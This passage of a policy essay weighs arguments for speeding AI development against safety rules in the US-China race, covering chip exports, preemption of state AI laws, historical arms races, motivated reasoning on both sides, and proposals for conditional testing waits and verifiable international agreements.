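China's AI rules help test claims about how much a given regulation would affect the race. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Chinese companies must have their training data and models extensively vetted before release, and that China has still become a serious competitor. Carnegie doesn't claim that the rules helped China catch up. But anyone who says that a disclosure law would lose the race should explain why China has stayed competitive under much heavier rules.

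Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A person with 30 seconds on television will leave out the marginal effect even if they know it. It's fairer to ask for the missing part first, and to count the sign as evidence of motivated reasoning only if they don't supply it.

### Selling chips to the rival

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China. Three days later he signed the order against state AI laws, citing a race with adversaries. The chip sales give China more computing power, even though the order removes rules at home to keep China from catching up.

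Scott Alexander compares the effects of such policies in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He puts the American advantage in computing power at 10 to 30 times, and cites an estimate that large sales of advanced chips to China would cut it to about twofold. He treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years, so a fall from ten times to two would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months, about 80 times the three to six days he allows for safety rules. Limited sales would shorten the lead by less, but even a tenth of this loss would be several times larger than the loss from safety rules.

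Alexander also describes a cheap way to protect America's lead, which is to stop chip smuggling. The responsible agency had about $50 million a year for its work on chips, and smuggling could reduce America's advantage in newly added computing power from 31 times to 10. One might expect someone mainly worried about China to start there. Yet Sacks, a strong opponent of safety regulation, also worked to dismantle export controls. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, accused the government of being determined to lose the race "in the name of winning the AI race".

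Supporters of exports have several replies. Sacks argued that the country whose technology spreads fastest and has the most partners will win, and that a Biden-era rule of almost 200 pages hindered even close allies. Mowshowitz accepted that some allies deserved better treatment, but expected that chips sold to less reliable partners would reach China. Others argue that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American products and takes customers away from Huawei. Alexander answers that China is determined to make its own chips and would use American ones in the meantime.

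Two further arguments are hard to reconcile with opposing safety rules. One is that a chip shortage forces Chinese researchers to become more efficient. If so, expensive safety rules should do the same for Americans. The other is that a modest American lead is safer than a large one, which would alarm China. Anyone who believes that can't also object to a safety rule on the grounds that it might shrink the lead.

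The argument about customers and dependence is the best of these, and it makes sense if the race is for market share. But in that case AI is closer to an ordinary technology, and a country that loses some customers can win them back. An exporter who takes this view shouldn't oppose a safety rule by claiming that second place would be permanent. They could still oppose it as a waste of money. Someone who likes free trade and light regulation could also support both of Trump's policies without mentioning China.

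Someone can also worry about regulation and be consistent about chips. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan calls some of the case for chip exports motivated reasoning and thinks restrictions on chip sales are probably good, even though they help Huawei.

People can also start from the same premise, such as the need to beat China, and reach opposite conclusions about state AI laws without anyone being inconsistent. Cruz uses competition with China to argue for preempting those laws, while *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, uses it to argue against preemption. It argues that China's government can order people to adopt AI, whereas Americans have to trust the technology first, so removing protections could slow adoption.

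### The cases compared

In this table, "yes" means that the argument for speed, as its main supporters made it, passes. A dash means that the question doesn't apply or there is too little evidence to answer it.

| Argument for speed | States the effect | Allows some constraints | Premise true, or revised when wrong | Uses cheaper ways to gain speed | Says when to slow | Consistent across policies |
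|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, after the Strasbourg discovery | No | – | No | – | Partly | – |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | No | – | Yes | – | No | – |
| Missile gap | Partly | No | No | – | No | – |
| Covid vaccine programmes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | No | No | – | No | No | – |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | No | Partly | – | No | No | No |
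| Federal AI bills, 2026 | No | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | – |
| EU postponement | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | – |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses about rivals | Partly | Yes | – | – | Partly | – |
| Pentagon's January memorandum | No | Partly | – | Partly | No | No |
| Trump's reply to the pacing campaign | No | Partly | – | – | No | – |
| Amodei's case against a full pause | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | Yes |

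Some entries are debatable, such as the "partly" for the atomic scientists, who had a natural stopping point but mostly worked past it.

The Covid programmes gained speed without dropping the large trials, and those trials showed within months whether each vaccine worked, an advantage the others lacked. The row covers only the programmes, not every argument people made for haste. Trump's attack on the FDA's safety-data rule, for example, would have done much worse.

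The argument for the hydrogen bomb shows several signs of motivated reasoning, yet its premise about the Soviet programme was true. The claim of a missile gap was false, though its supporters had exact numbers, which look like the kind of evidence the other cases lacked. They held to those numbers after the missiles failed to appear.

Most of the AI cases have a dash in the third column because nobody has yet tested the premises that matter most, such as whether superintelligence would give one country permanent control. With so little evidence, it matters more whether a speaker says what effect speed would have and when to slow down. Amodei's argument does fairly well because he limits the delay to the size of the American lead, though he doesn't say how much risk the delay would remove. The moratorium's supporters could have improved their case most easily by exempting the laws that hardly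 affect frontier developers.

### Motives, and Yudkowsky's argument about breaking rules

Passing all six tests doesn't prove that an argument is correct, and people with a motive for making an argument are sometimes right. The Army and the Navy, for instance, made the most accurate forecasts of Soviet missiles even though they stood to gain financially from low numbers.

A motive affects how much we can rely on a person's word. If Nvidia would say that chip exports help America whether or not they do, its claim is no evidence either way. Its figures on what Chinese customers buy instead of its chips might still be good evidence, and others can check them.

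In the 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that evolution has shaped people to take power when they can while sincerely believing that they do it for everyone's good. He concluded that people should suspect their own reasoning when it tells them that the greater good requires breaking a rule, especially if they would gain from breaking it. He thought people should keep certain ethical rules even when they seem to have a good argument for an exception.

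As an invented example, suppose that breaking a rule is justified on 1 occasion in 100. People recognise nine out of ten of those occasions, but they also talk themselves into an exception on a tenth of the others. Over 1,000 occasions, they break the rule 108 times and are right 9 times, or about 8%. If they can't improve their judgement, and each mistake does about as much harm as a justified exception does good, they would do better never to break the rule.

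The obvious objection is that this also forbids the nine justified exceptions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computer warning of incoming American missiles and reported a false alarm instead of an attack. He was right, and strict obedience might have been catastrophic. The result also depends on how rare justified exceptions are. If one occasion in five justified an exception, the same person would be right 69% of the time when they thought they had found one.

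Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing when good exceptions are rare and the person deciding stands to benefit. Petrov had little to gain from his decision. A company that builds a technology it considers dangerous, arguing that others would build it less carefully, could get rich from the exception it is making. So could a company that drops a safety promise because its rivals might not keep a similar one. Either company might be right, but someone else should also judge whether its exception is justified.

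Rules can allow exceptions without letting the people who want them decide when they apply. The FDA authorized the Covid vaccines under an emergency procedure that existed before the pandemic and had its own standard of evidence, and the agency decided whether each company had met that standard.

### The same signs among safety advocates

People who argue for caution have interests too. Safety organisations need donors who take the danger seriously, and researchers who issue warnings gain an audience if those warnings seem important. Groups that test models would have more work and influence if testing became compulsory. A leading company may benefit from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

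Arguments for slowing down omit the marginal effect at least as often. People often give the probability of disaster without saying how much a particular law would reduce it. Treating extinction as infinitely bad would justify any constraint, just as some arguments for speed would defeat any constraint.

Some warnings have also outlived the evidence for them. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. It released the model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That was a reasonable way to handle a warning, because OpenAI looked for the harm and changed its policy. A less careful advocate could say after every harmless release that the danger will come with the next model. This might be true, since models do become more capable, but the advocate ought to say what a model would have to do, or fail to do,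 for the warning to count as wrong. (One uneventful year says little about a disaster that someone thought had a 2% chance of happening that year. It says much more about one that they thought was nearly certain.)

Safety advocates also draw opposite policies from the same premise. The belief that AI could destroy humanity has led some people to call for a halt and others to found companies that build it, hoping to be more careful. A smaller example comes from the comments on Mowshowitz's essay about chips, in which he wrote that a government committed to winning the race should at least try to win it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked why anyone worried about a race would urge that, since it seems likely to undermine international cooperation. Another commenter defended Mowshowitz, who thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon, by saying he was showing people who do want to race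 what their own view implies. That is a legitimate way to argue if writers make clear which premises they don't share, and Mowshowitz did say he disagreed with prioritizing winning the race.

Some advocates of caution pass the test of naming the conditions that would change their position. Lifland, for example, says when he would give up on a pause. An advocate who can't name any circumstances in which development should speed up again has the same gap in their argument as an official who can't name any in which it should slow down.

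### What to expect when a constraint starts to bind

The argument from high stakes is likely to come up when a constraint is about to burden somebody. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act a month before its rules for general-purpose models took effect. OpenAI started rewriting its framework when a valuable model came close to the highest threshold.

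The timing is suspicious, but honest objections also arrive late, because a rule's drawbacks become clearer once somebody drafts the text and engineers work out how to comply. Since Babcock and colleagues found that telling people about the bias had no effect, an accusation of motivated reasoning probably won't change an opponent's mind. It would be more useful to ask both sides to write down the weaknesses in their own case, starting with the advocate.

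The advocate therefore has to estimate how much harm the delay would do. Suppose a law requires four weeks of testing before a release. If the testing stops all American frontier research for those four weeks, it has to cut the risk of disaster by about 1.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, using the invented values from earlier. If researchers keep working and lose only one week, the required cut is about 0.3 points. Both sides can check how much research would stop, which is easier than agreeing on how dangerous China is.

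The risk reduction also needs an estimate, and breaking it into parts helps. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause a disaster, a 30% chance that the test finds it, and an 80% chance that the company then fixes it or cancels the release. Multiplying these gives a reduction in risk of about 0.5 percentage points. The test is worthwhile if it sets research back by one week but not if it sets it back by four. All three figures are guesses, but an opponent can say which one is too high, and the advocate can look for a better test or a stronger guarantee that the company will act on the result.

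Rules that also bind rivals answer much of the remaining worry about them. Within its borders, a country can apply a rule to everyone who sells there, including foreign companies. Binding another country requires an agreement, and according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement can work only if each country can detect a secret advance by the other and respond before the advance becomes decisive. Suppose a secret project needed 12 months to gain a decisive lead and inspectors took 8 months to notice it. The agreement could work if the other country then took 3 months to catch up, but it would fail if catching up took 6. *Agreements Have a Clock* also finds that countries have less time to respond when they are more alike in capability, so an agreement may be easier to keep while one of them has a clear lead. The public in rival countries may support an agreement, since *Governing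 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found the strongest support for AI regulation in China, Britain and the United States.

Finally, both sides should agree in advance on what would tighten or relax the constraint. Kunda describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people judged more carefully when they expected to justify their conclusions, but only if they learned they would have to before seeing the evidence. Kunda also reports that time pressure makes several biases worse. Both findings suggest that a company or government should choose its thresholds before it has a valuable model waiting for release.

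A law could, for instance, set a 60-day wait before a model's release, shorten it to 14 days if independent evaluators confirmed that a Chinese developer was less than three months behind, and lengthen it if the model failed a named test. An agency that doesn't profit from the release would decide whether either condition had been met. Opponents of the wait would have to say how large a lead would make it acceptable, and supporters would have to say which test results would be good enough to end it.
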